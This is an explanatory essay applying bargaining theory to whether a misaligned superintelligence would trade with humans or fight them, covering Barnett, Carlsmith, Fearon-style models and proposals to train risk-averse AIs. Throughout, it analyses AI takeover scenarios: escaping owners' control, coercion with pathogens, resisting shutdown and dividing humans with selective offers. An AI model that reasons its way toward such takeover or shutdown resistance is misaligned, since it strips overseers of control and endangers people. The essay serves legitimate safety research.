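# Would a superintelligence trade with humans or fight them? What bargaining theory predicts

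## The question and the case for expecting trade

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and political science, studies how parties with conflicting interests divide what they both want, and when they fight over it instead. Several writers have used it to ask how an AI far more capable than people, with goals people do not share, would get what it wanted. Some researchers on AI risk have long argued that it would overpower humanity. Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, thinks that even a very powerful AI would lack a strong incentive to kill or steal, because war is usually less efficient than compromise.

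Barnett set out his reasoning in a July 2024 comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He argued that an AI that tried to seize the world by force would have to spend resources on fighting, and that everyone with something to lose would resist it, including other AIs whose goals its victory would thwart. The attempt could also fail. Someone might expose the plan early, or the AI might lose the war, and the winners would then shut it down. An AI that wants only paperclips (the stock example in this literature of a goal no human shares) could instead act lawfully. It could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy "a gargantuan number of paperclips" with the proceeds. If it is even slightly risk-averse, it should prefer this course.

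Barnett does not assume that AIs will be weaker or kinder than humans. He doubts that they would unite against humans, and expects any future war of conquest to be fought between coalitions that each include both humans and AIs. He also thinks the opposing argument would apply to conflicts between humans, and would get them wrong. His own values differ at least partly from those of almost everyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

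### Superintelligence, misalignment and instrumental convergence

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including planning, technology and strategy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker notion, which Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines as a computer system as capable as humans at any task. The philosopher Simon Goldstein writes about AGI in *Will AI and humanity go to war*, so his conclusions may not apply to a superintelligence, which would almost certainly win a war. A superintelligence also need not be a single machine. Barnett expects many AIs with different goals, while Thompson's bleaker cases involve a single AI without rivals. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the whole population of AI systems as one bargaining party for most of his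 results.

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what humans want, and it gives human welfare little or no weight for its own sake. It may be indifferent to humans rather than hostile. Training can produce such goals by accident, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects small examples. One agent, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad doubts that such accidents will become catastrophic. He also notes that common definitions of misalignment are broad enough to include an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much. Writers on trade and war usually mean something much worse. Thompson grants the pessimists' assumption that the AI gives human welfare no weight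 at all, to see whether catastrophe follows.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most final goals give an agent reason to seek resources, power and its own survival. In Thompson's example, an AI meant to clean a factory does better if it can amass the supplies it needs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of the thesis in 2012. Thorstad separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from the stronger claims that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity is permanently disempowered. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI that gives human welfare no weight lacks at least the second of those reasons, so if it refrains from robbery, it probably does so because of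 its incentives.

Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* goes directly from the claim that disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of misaligned goals to the prediction that an AI with such a goal will try it. But wanting resources does not alone determine how an agent gets them. In Thompson's example, an AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc at the market price, in exchange for money, work or computing power, or it can steal it. Instrumental convergence explains why the AI wants the zinc, but its choice between buying and stealing depends on which leaves it better off, and that depends on what the owners, or anyone else, can do to a thief.

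Carlsmith's framework makes the comparison general. A rational AI attempts a takeover only if the attempt looks better to it than its best benign alternative, once it has counted the chance of failure, how bad failure would be, and any aversion it has to the methods involved. Leaving that aversion aside, let p be the AI's chance of winning, W the value it puts on winning, L the value it puts on losing, cA its cost of fighting and B the value of its best peaceful course. It fights only if

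pW + (1 − p)L − cA > B.

In an invented example, W is 100 and L is 0. If p is 0.99 and cA is 1, the left side is 98, so the AI would keep the peace only if doing so were worth at least 98 to it. If p is 0.6 and cA is 10, the threshold falls to 50. Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments for AI catastrophe assume a case like the first, in which takeover is very easy, almost sure to succeed and possible by many routes. Even an AI with a small ambition might then attempt it. He cites Bostrom's example of a machine told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. Barnett's paperclip trader illustrates the other side of the inequality, where B grows with what an AI can get lawfully.

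### What "trade or fight" runs together

The phrase suggests two possibilities. There are at least four, and for the humans involved they are very different.

Voluntary trade is an exchange that either side could refuse and still keep what it had. For example, a mining company that sells the AI a tonne of zinc at the market price could have refused and kept the zinc.

A coerced settlement also avoids fighting, but the weaker side accepts it only because fighting would be even worse. For example, an AI that could release a lethal pathogen might offer not to if governments hand over half the world's power stations. Both sides may well prefer this bargain to a pandemic and a war. Mohseni stresses that an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both parties and still leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met.

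Most people probably picture an AI taking over while humans resist. The AI copies itself out of its owners' reach, governments try to shut it down, and it disables their armies and takes control.

AIs could displace people without a fight, making no threats and perhaps committing no crime. They would earn more than people and outbid them for land, energy and materials. Farmland would give way to data centres and solar panels, and food would cost more than most people could earn. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who is otherwise hopeful about human jobs, makes an exception for something like this: if computing can be made from energy, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI.

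Takeover in the broad sense means that the AI gains lasting control over resources and decisions without human consent. It could do this through threats or displacement as well as war, a possibility discussed in some of the replies to Barnett's comment, on the same page as Carlsmith's essay. Erich Grunewald pointed out that Barnett's considerations applied equally to early modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence was costly, the Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, and no single human controlled everything, yet the Neanderthals died out, largely through human activity. Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out this way, but he denied that, without shared values, a more intelligent population generally develops goals that lead to the other's extinction.

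In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt worried that AIs that had lawfully come to dominate the economy might decide humans were using too many resources. They might then use legitimate means to reduce humans' rights and later cull their numbers, until a small population lived in something like a nature reserve. Barnett agreed that people should try to shape the future for the better, but he regards a peaceful takeover, in which AIs lawfully accumulate almost all the wealth, as much better than a violent one and not very bad in itself. His forecast of peace therefore does not imply that humans will stay in charge, so it is less reassuring to people who worry about losing control as well as about war.

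### The two arguments, premise by premise

Two lines of reasoning support the expectation of peace, and writers often mix them. The bargaining argument runs as follows.

1. Fighting would cost the AI something.
2. So some settlement is better than fighting for both sides.
3. Rational parties will reach such a settlement and keep it.
4. The settlement leaves humans tolerably well off.

The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model of war explains why the destructiveness of fighting makes a settlement possible that both sides prefer: they can share whatever fighting would have destroyed. Premise 3 contains two claims. To reach a settlement, the sides must roughly agree on their chances of victory, and for it to last, neither must be able to gain by breaking it later. Premise 4 needs separate support because a settlement can be better than defeat and still be miserable.

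The trade argument is shorter.

1. Humans have a comparative advantage in something.
2. So exchange with humans benefits the AI.
3. So the AI will keep humans as partners.

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers do, so even someone who is worse at making everything can have one. Barnett made a related argument in April 2024 in his thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. He expects unaligned AIs to seek legal personhood, get jobs and trade their labour for property. He thinks humans may well end up better off, because scale and specialisation create wealth. But he has humans trading their property as well as their services, so his argument relies on AIs continuing to respect human ownership, which is not among the premises of comparative advantage.

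Either argument could hold without the other, since people might be hard to fight even if they had nothing to sell, or do useful work even if they could not resist. Both assume that people can bargain with an AI. One commenter on Goldstein's post had always pictured an AI disaster as more like a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, which nobody negotiates with. According to Mohseni, bargaining theory applies as long as AI systems act as if they pursue goals, each side's conduct affects the other, and the division of resources depends on what each would get if cooperation broke down. The parties need not talk, and the theory requires no assumptions about machines' inner lives.

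### Defenders and critics

The list below covers the main writers, besides Barnett, who expect trade or law to keep protecting humans, or who at least think catastrophe is far from certain. The entries on Smith, Altman, Hanson, and Salib and Goldstein are based on Mohseni's survey.

- Noah Smith argues that well-paid jobs may remain for most humans even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited.
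- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects humans to keep an edge over AI because they care about one another.
- The economist Robin Hanson puts his trust in a law that all parties accept, under which humans could live on retirement income from what they own.
- Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, so that repeated trade becomes possible. They set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from humans.
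- Katja Grace takes on the retort that humans do not trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023) she calls the reasoning behind it broadly wrong.
- Garett Jones, whose tweets are the starting point of *AGI & War*, notes that the powerful already find it better to trade with the powerless than to destroy them. The reply there is that humans are at present the most valuable factor of production, and that AGI would change this.
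- Thompson argues that even an AI indifferent to humans would often stop short of full plunder, for instance because it wants something left to take later.

On the other side:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs with alien preferences to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, summarise the thesis of their book before attacking it. Yudkowsky objects to the trade argument in particular that a strong party may gain more by killing a weak one and taking its property.
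- Goldstein belongs here too. In his paper on war he grants that most conflicts end without one, but thinks the usual causes of war unusually likely between humans and AI.
- *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contains the argument that negotiation relies on a balance of power, and compares AI to an invasive species moving into the niche that humans occupy.
- Mohseni concludes that once humans have lost their leverage, meaning anything they can withhold from an AI or any cost they can impose on it, only an AI that cares about them will leave them as well off as they were before AI.

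## Why two rational sides can usually avoid a costly war

Suppose an AI and humanity fight for a year, and the AI ends up with 70% of the world's power stations, some of them in ruins. Both sides would have been better off splitting the stations 70/30 at the start, while they were all intact. According to Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the central puzzle about war is why two sides that could foresee this would still fight. Fearon argues that most standard explanations do not address this puzzle.

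If the AI expected to gain more from war than it would lose, that would explain at most why it preferred war to leaving things as they were. Humans could still have offered it something better than the status quo. Fearon makes a similar objection to the view that states fight because no world government stops them. The lack of a government explains why war is possible, but not why both sides pass up an agreement they would prefer. He sets aside wars that irrational leaders start, and wars in which leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He asks how two rational parties, each acting as a unit, could end up fighting.

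### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model two parties divide a prize worth 1. Here they are the AI, which gets a share x, and humans, who get 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize. The AI wins with probability p and pays cA whether it wins or loses, so it values war at

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA.

It therefore accepts any peaceful share of at least p − cA. Humans win with probability 1 − p and pay cH, so war is worth 1 − p − cH to them. They accept a settlement if

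1 − x ≥ 1 − p − cH, which is the same as x ≤ p + cH.

Both sides accept when

p − cA ≤ x ≤ p + cH.

This is the bargaining range. Subtracting one end from the other gives its width, cA + cH. A higher p, meaning a stronger AI, moves the range in the AI's favour, but the width depends only on the costs, as long as neither end runs past 0 or 1.

For example, let p be 0.7 and both costs 0.1. War is worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.2 to humans. The two add up to 0.8, because fighting uses up the other 0.2. Any division that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good for both sides as war. If the AI gets 0.7, each side gets 0.1 more than it would from war.

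The model does not determine where in the range the two sides will settle. In *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, one side makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. If the AI made the demand, it would ask for 0.8. Humans would get 0.2, the same as they expected from war, and the AI would get everything saved by avoiding war. If humans made the demand, they would keep 0.4.

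Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so cA depends on how much the AI cares about winning as well as on the damage it would suffer. An AI that wanted the resources of whole galaxies might regard the loss of every data centre on Earth as trivial. Its cA would then be close to zero, but humans' costs would still leave a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If cA is 0.001 and cH is 0.1, the range runs from 0.699 to 0.8, and the most humans could hope to keep falls from 0.4 to about 0.3.

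Goldstein uses a slightly different version in *Will AI and humanity go to war*. War destroys a fraction d of the prize, whoever wins, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. If p is 0.7 and d is 0.2, fighting is worth 0.56 to the AI and 0.24 to humans, so any split that gives the AI between 0.56 and 0.76 leaves both sides at least as well off as war would. This range is as wide as in the first example but lower, because the AI is more likely to win and so expects to lose more from damage to the prize.

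### Why conflicting goals are not enough

The derivation does not require the two sides to want similar things. Their interests are completely opposed, since whatever one gains the other loses. If the AI wanted the power stations for making paperclips and humans wanted them for heating homes, the range would still run from 0.6 to 0.8. In this model, conflicting goals lead to war only if something also stops the two sides from reaching or keeping a bargain.

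An AI's goals can still affect bargaining. An AI that enjoyed fighting for its own sake would have a negative cA, and if its enjoyment exceeded humans' costs, the bargaining range would disappear. A misaligned AI that is indifferent to humans doesn't enjoy fighting them for its own sake. Its goals also affect how much it values the prize, and how much it values a small part compared with the whole.

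Fearon finds three reasons rational parties could still go to war. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and reason to hide or exaggerate it. They may face a commitment problem, where a deal that both prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Or the prize may be indivisible, so that no available division is one both sides prefer to war. He finds indivisibility the least convincing. It deserves more attention when one side is an AI, because people most fear losing their lives and their control over the future, and neither is easy to divide.

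### Can survival and the future be divided?

Suppose that the prize in the first example is all or nothing. War is worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.2 to humans, so each side prefers fighting to getting nothing. They therefore fight, although both would have preferred a 70–30 split if one had been possible. Higher costs could prevent the war. If cH were above 0.3, humans would do better to hand over everything than to fight.

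Fearon doubts that many prizes are impossible to divide. Most disputes involve several issues, and a party that gets its way on one can offer money or concessions on another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did for construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain. Fearon supposes that nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate, but he attributes that to convention and domestic politics rather than to thrones being impossible to share.

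An AI that is indifferent to humans wants the land, energy and materials they use, and perhaps safety from their interference, but does not want them dead for its own satisfaction. It can have more or less of each thing it wants, so the two sides would be bargaining over how much humans keep. Survival still looks indivisible to the humans, because a settlement that leaves them less than their subsistence share, the smallest share of resources on which they can live, may be worth no more to them than total defeat. They would survive if they kept at least that share.

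A superintelligence may also need few resources to protect itself from human interference. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. The same commenter thought that killing most humans might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for a weaker AI. A settlement would remove that reason to kill people, because there would be no war to win.

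Control of the long-run future is harder to divide. Humans could keep the solar system while an AI took everything else, but whichever side was stronger a century later could change that division. Goldstein suggests that, nearer to the present, humans and AIs might disagree about whether AIs may improve themselves or whether humans may keep an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would make the AIs somewhat stronger.

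Humans might be able to compensate an AI for giving way on such points, even if it has one strange goal. If instrumental convergence is right, energy, computing power and money help with nearly any goal, so humans could offer those. This works only if the AI could not easily take them by force, so the offer becomes less useful as p rises.

If the prize can't be divided, a lottery can give both sides more than they expect from war, without any payment. If the AI gets the whole prize with probability 0.7 and humans get it with probability 0.3, the AI expects 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it expects from war, and humans expect 0.3 instead of 0.2. But after the draw, the loser has nothing and would still expect 0.6 (the AI) or 0.2 (humans) from war, so it fights. The lottery prevents war only if the loser can't or won't go back on it. Powell (2006) concludes that such cases are commitment problems,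 and that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war.

AIs may be better than humans at keeping this kind of promise. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that an AGI could make copies of itself and let the other party inspect them until it trusted the AGI's commitments. This would probably work better between two AIs, because humans might not understand what they were inspecting and cannot offer copies of themselves in return.

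### An AI that would rather gamble

So far we have assumed that the AI values a guaranteed 70% of the prize as much as a 70% chance of winning all of it. Economists call such an agent risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent prefers the guaranteed share, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble. Fearon's result requires each side to be risk-neutral or risk-averse.

Let u(x) be the value the AI puts on a share x, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The AI now accepts a share only if u(x) ≥ p − cA. In the running example, u(x) must be at least 0.6, while risk-neutral humans still refuse to give the AI more than 0.8. The table shows the results for five invented versions of u.

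| The AI's attitude | u(x) | Smallest share it accepts | Shares both sides accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √x | 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.8 |
| Risk-neutral | x | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Mildly risk-seeking | x² | about 0.775 | 0.775 to 0.8 |
| Strongly risk-seeking | x³ | about 0.84 | none |
| Needs near-total control | 0 below 0.95, otherwise 1 | 0.95 | none |

If humans were risk-averse, they would concede more to avoid a war, which could make a deal possible again. For example, if they valued their share at its square root, they would let the AI have up to 96% of the prize. They could then reach a deal with the strongly risk-seeking AI, but they would keep only between 4% and 16%.

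Fearon thinks that risk-seeking leaders are rare, because leaders usually want to keep their territory and power. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps betting until the state is gone, and mentions Hitler as a possible case. An AI would have little to lose by rebelling if humans would modify it or shut it down as soon as it openly pursued its own goal. It might then look risk-seeking when it had no good alternative. A better offer could change that AI's mind, but might not satisfy one that actually liked risk.

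An AI might need near-total control if its goal required certainty that nobody could ever interfere, since humans with 10% of the world's resources might still build a rival. But an AI can want everything and still settle for less. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would prefer an undivided universe because that would leave more resources for its open-ended preferences. Every party in Fearon's model also prefers more to less. An AI with an insatiable goal, one that more resources can always serve better, could have any of the first four attitudes in the table. If the number of paperclips it makes rises in proportion to its resources, it is risk-neutral and would accept 0.6. The bargaining range closes only if the last part of the prize is worth much more to the AI than the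 first.

Even then, a lottery could in principle prevent a war. If the AI gets everything with probability q and otherwise nothing, the lottery is worth q to it, however it values the shares in between. If humans are risk-neutral, any q between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good as war for both sides. But the lottery works only if the loser honours the result, so a taste for risk creates the same commitment problem as an indivisible prize.

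### When a small share is nearly as good as everything

Many agents are risk-averse because they value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. This matters for an older argument about AI. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to improve themselves, and could behave harmfully even with harmless goals, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these tendencies are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. If a rebellion is less likely to succeed, the AI also has less reason to attempt one.

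Like Carlsmith later, Shulman weighs cooperation against an attempt at aggression that might fail. If victory is worth 1 to the AI, defeat 0 and cooperation k, it cooperates if

k > p − cA.

For a risk-neutral AI that can trust humans to hand over what they promise, k is the share they offer. For an AI that values additional resources much less as it gains more, a thousandth of the prize might be enough to make k equal to 0.9, and it would keep the peace even with an 85% chance of victory. Shulman suggests that if people cannot build reliably safe AIs, they might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

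Modest demands do not always prevent war. Bostrom's machine with a fixed paperclip target needs few resources, but it would take over the world to be slightly surer that it had met the target. Its k might be 0.999. That is high enough to keep the peace if p is 0.9, but not if p is 0.9999 and the fighting itself does it no harm.

The value of cooperating also depends on what humans do to AIs that cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that humans may shut down. Whether the AI does better by confronting them depends partly on the chance of shutdown and on how heavily it discounts the future. Suppose an AI would value its peaceful share at 0.9, but expects a 40% chance that humans will shut it down even if it cooperates and leave it with nothing. The value it places on cooperating, k, is then 0.54, so it fights if war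 is worth 0.6 to it.

Economic growth could make a small share more attractive. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that for large quantities of resources it is often better to measure utility on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of utility. An AI with logarithmic utility might have a 70% chance of winning everything and be left with 1 unit if it loses. If fighting uses up no resources, this AI would settle for about 25 units out of 100, but for about 16,000 out of a million, which is only 1.6%. An AI that values every unit equally would want about 70% in both cases.

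### Training AIs to take the safer payment

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies give their AIs diminishing returns on purpose. Its starting point is a risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over the universe, which would want more than half of the universe to stay loyal. Apart from the expense, paying an AI that much might help it seize the rest, and it might not believe the offer in the first place. Forethought would instead try to train AIs to behave roughly as if their utility were

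u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly returns diminish. This utility never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes.

Suppose that α is 0.01, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. The AI also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will really pay the x dollars they promise. Owning the universe is worth almost exactly 1 to it, so rebellion is worth 0.5. It cooperates if

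0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

An x of about $394 is enough. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, that equals a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. If α is 10,000 times smaller, x rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought expects a day of superintelligent labour to be worth much more than that.

The sums are so small because a modest payment nearly satisfies this AI, which leaves it caring mostly about its chance of being paid. If it thought that chance was only 49%, no offer would be large enough. The scheme therefore fails with an AI that is almost certain to win, and Forethought intends it mainly for earlier and weaker systems. An AI can also be too risk-averse to cooperate. It might prefer a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394 for cooperating.

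Some current models are mildly risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured their risk premium, the share of a gamble's expected value that they would give up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million. Over the same range, Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 10% to 24%, while GPT 5.6 Sol started out risk-neutral and reached about 8%. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral. The larger models may be copying human behaviour in their training data, or later training may have taught them to be careful when more is at stake.

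These premiums are far below what Forethought has in mind. An AI with a 15% premium would still want more than 40% of the universe in exchange for giving up a 50% chance of getting all of it. Further training might raise the premium. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training models to have a particular character can make them risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. The models had 9 to 31 billion parameters, and it is still unclear whether their preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy their cooperation. In Forethought's initial experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. But nobody can safely test whether an AI would choose payment over a real opportunity to take over the world.

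## What a settlement gives the side that would almost certainly lose

In the running example, the AI has a 70% chance of winning, and humans can keep up to 40% of the prize. A superintelligence would probably have a much higher chance of winning and lose much less by fighting. In Fearon's model, there is still a settlement that both sides prefer to war, but the humans' share shrinks towards zero.

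### As victory becomes certain

The AI accepts any share of at least p − cA, so the most humans can keep is

1 − (p − cA) = 1 − p + cA.

If p is 0.999 and cA is 0.001, humans can keep at most 0.2% of the prize. The table gives this and other invented cases.

| AI's chance of winning (p) | AI's cost of fighting (cA) | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 15% |
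| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 0 | nothing |

The formula adds the humans' chance of winning, 1 − p, to the AI's cost of fighting. When the AI is almost sure to win, 1 − p is close to zero, so humans can keep a substantial share only if the AI's cost of fighting is high. The AI is equally likely to win in the fourth and fifth rows, but humans get about 50 times as much in the fifth because the AI's cost of fighting is higher.

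*AGI & War* gives some reason to expect a low cA. It replies to Garett Jones that conquerors who kill people today destroy much of what they could have taken. An AI that could do all the work itself would lose far less by killing them.

The humans' own cost of fighting, cH, doesn't improve their terms. They prefer surrendering everything to fighting whenever cH is greater than 1 − p, their chance of winning. In the running example, cH had to be above 0.3, but if p is 0.999, it only has to be above 0.001. An AI that could make a single final demand would then demand the whole prize, and rational humans would hand it over.

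Predicting that there will be no war is different from predicting that humans will do well. A large imbalance of power makes war less likely because the weaker side has so little to gain by fighting, but the expected result is capitulation rather than trade. For example, Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours of the invasion in April 1940, with very little fighting, but the surrender was not a trade.

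Barnett has pointed to unequal parties who trade. Billionaires pay their workers, and some countries have almost no army, yet neither their neighbours nor the United States invades them. But a billionaire who robbed his staff would face the police, and a country that annexed a defenceless neighbour might face sanctions or a war with someone else. In these cases p may be high in a straight fight between the two parties, but cA is not close to zero. These cases support Barnett's forecast only if a superintelligence would face similarly serious consequences for robbing humans.

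A risk-averse AI would settle for slightly less than a risk-neutral one. If it valued a share of the prize at the square root of that share, it would accept 99.6% in the 0.2% case, and humans could keep 0.4%. This benefit also disappears if the AI is certain to win at no cost, because it then faces no risk. It would then leave humans something only if part of the prize could fully satisfy its goal, or if it cared about humans for their own sake.

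*Agenda*, a proposal for the infrastructure that trading with partly misaligned AIs would require, describes two invented negotiations in which a side's share shrinks with its chance of winning. In one, an AI thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over and offers to leave humans 80%. The developers then reveal countermeasures that cut its real chance to 5%, and humans get a larger share. In the other, the AI has a 99.9% chance and offers humans 0.1% of the reachable universe. *Agenda* presents this second bargain as a way to salvage something after a catastrophic failure of alignment. It also concludes that better security and alignment let humans give up less in a deal, because they reduce what the AI could get on its own.

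### A share too small to live on

In the model so far, humans value every share in proportion to its size, so 0.2% is a poor settlement but better than nothing. But people need a certain amount of food, land and energy to stay alive. Fearon's model has no such minimum, so what follows is an extension of it and not a result from his paper.

Let S be the subsistence share. An agreement can keep humans alive only if the AI would leave them at least that much:

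S ≤ 1 − p + cA.

Suppose S is 0.05 and cA is 0.001. The condition then holds only if p is 0.951 or lower. If the AI's chance of winning is higher than that, it would not accept any settlement that keeps everyone alive, even if both sides agree exactly on the odds and always keep their promises.

Humans then have little to lose by resisting. A settlement below S is worth no more to them than defeat, since they die either way, and the suffering a war would cause deters them less if they expect to die anyway. If p is 0.999, fighting gives them a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival, while the settlement gives them none. The same inequality that predicted surrender when even a tiny share had some value now predicts that they will fight.

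This is a version of Fearon's indivisible prize, because humanity cannot survive on less than a subsistence share. A lottery could again do better than war in theory. If humans had a 4% chance of receiving the 5% they need, the AI would give up 0.2% on average, which is the most it would concede, and humans would be 40 times as likely to survive as in a war. But if they lost the draw, they would still have strong reason to fight.

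A smaller population needs less, however, so a settlement could save some people. If 5% of the prize supports 8.2 billion people, 0.2% supports about 330 million at the same standard. People promised a place might accept. Everyone else would have reason to resist both the AI and those who accepted. An AI that understood this could offer the places to whoever controlled the weapons, the power grid or the data centres. The model represents humanity as one party, so it leaves out the possibility that an AI might divide people with a small offer.

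If the AI is certain to win, p is 1 and the condition reduces to S ≤ cA. Bargaining alone can then keep everyone alive only if humans can make the AI lose at least as much by fighting them as it would by leaving them what they need.

### The dispute over a tiny share

In 2025 and 2026, Barnett and the blogger charlesd353 argued about roughly this condition. In *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, charlesd353 had already argued that people who can find work may still not earn enough to eat. A follow-up post discussed tweets in which Barnett again predicted a settlement and suggested that humans might be well off even with a very small share of the resources. The blogger granted that there would be a negotiation and asked what humans would get from it.

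In the scenario, an AI competed with humans for resources and could eliminate them at some cost to itself. Humans could then hold out for compensation up to that cost, as the last condition above states. The blogger tested a share of 0.01%, noting that Barnett had not given it as his central estimate.

Such a share would not be enough today. The blogger estimates that people would need over 5% of the world's land even if everyone lived as densely as people in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre. That is roughly right, since 8.2 billion people would take up about 6.3 million square kilometres, a little over 4% of all land or about 6% of habitable land. Present living standards require much more. Farms alone occupy 34% of all land, and people use nearly all the raw materials they extract. More efficient farming could reduce the area, but only over many years.

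The blogger doubted that humans could do enough damage to earn that much. Even if people resisted strongly, an AI could spread dangerous pathogens, poison water or destroy food supplies using far fewer resources than people need to live. Most of cA would therefore have to come from humans deliberately destroying things the AI wanted. Even using every nuclear weapon on Earth for sabotage might not be enough against an AI too widely distributed to switch off.

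The subsistence argument strengthens the humans' bargaining position in one respect. A threat to wreck the power stations is hard to believe from people who would have to live with the result, but easier to believe from people whom the proposed settlement would starve. The prospect of starving makes them more willing to carry out the threat, but it doesn't give them the ability to do enough damage.

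Barnett's answer to the problem of small shares is economic growth, because a small share of a much larger economy could be worth more than everything people own now. For 0.01% to equal all present wealth, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold. That would take about 310 years at 3% annual growth, 35 years at 30%, and a little over 13 years if the economy doubled every year.

But people have to eat in the meantime. The blogger added that GDP growth would not be enough unless material production also grew, and that the AI would have its own reasons to want resources early. If it hoped to spread through space, leaving resources for farms and clean air in the first years could slow construction of power plants and launch sites. Because the universe is expanding, every delay would also put some distant matter permanently out of its reach.

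How much an AI loses by leaving resources to humans depends on its patience. Suppose its resources double every year, however much it starts with. If it leaves humans 5% at the start, it reaches any given size 27 days later. If it leaves them all of today's farmland, the delay is about seven months. An AI with plans for billions of years loses very little by waiting 27 days. If a war had one chance in a thousand of ruining those plans, the AI should prefer to wait, provided that the settlement removed the danger. An AI that valued the near future much more, or was racing a rival, might not.

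The two sides of the debate are partly talking about different prizes. If the prize is the Earth as it is now, S is at least several per cent, and a 0.2% settlement would starve most people. If the prize is everything an AI might reach in the distant future, the AI could leave people the whole Earth and still have more than 99.8%, so Barnett's position looks much stronger. It still fails if the AI is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, because it would not have to concede even that tiny fraction.

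Barnett told the blogger that if AI transforms the economy this century, he puts the chance that a misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%. He also thought people would very likely trade at some point with AIs that did not share their exact values. The blogger replied that 5% was a lot, and that an AI indifferent to humans was presumably more dangerous than one with nearly human values.

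They also disagreed about what a settlement should be compared with. In bargaining theory, the alternative is war, and nearly any settlement is better than a war one is sure to lose. The blogger compared a settlement with the world today, because Barnett wants AI development to go faster. More than 6.5 billion people live on less than $30 a day, so the prospect of a settlement could justify hurrying only if it would raise their standard of living, not merely keep them alive.

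### Why Goldstein leaves superintelligence out

In *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein concludes that AIs with roughly human-level power might well go to war with humans. Such systems could mount cyberattacks, bioterrorism or drone attacks, but they would still face hard strategic questions about how to deal with humans. He excludes much weaker systems because they would pose little risk. He also excludes much stronger ones, because the costs of conflict fall as the disparity in power approaches its limit. A model of strategic conflict does not apply there, just as it does not apply to people who step on ant-hills.

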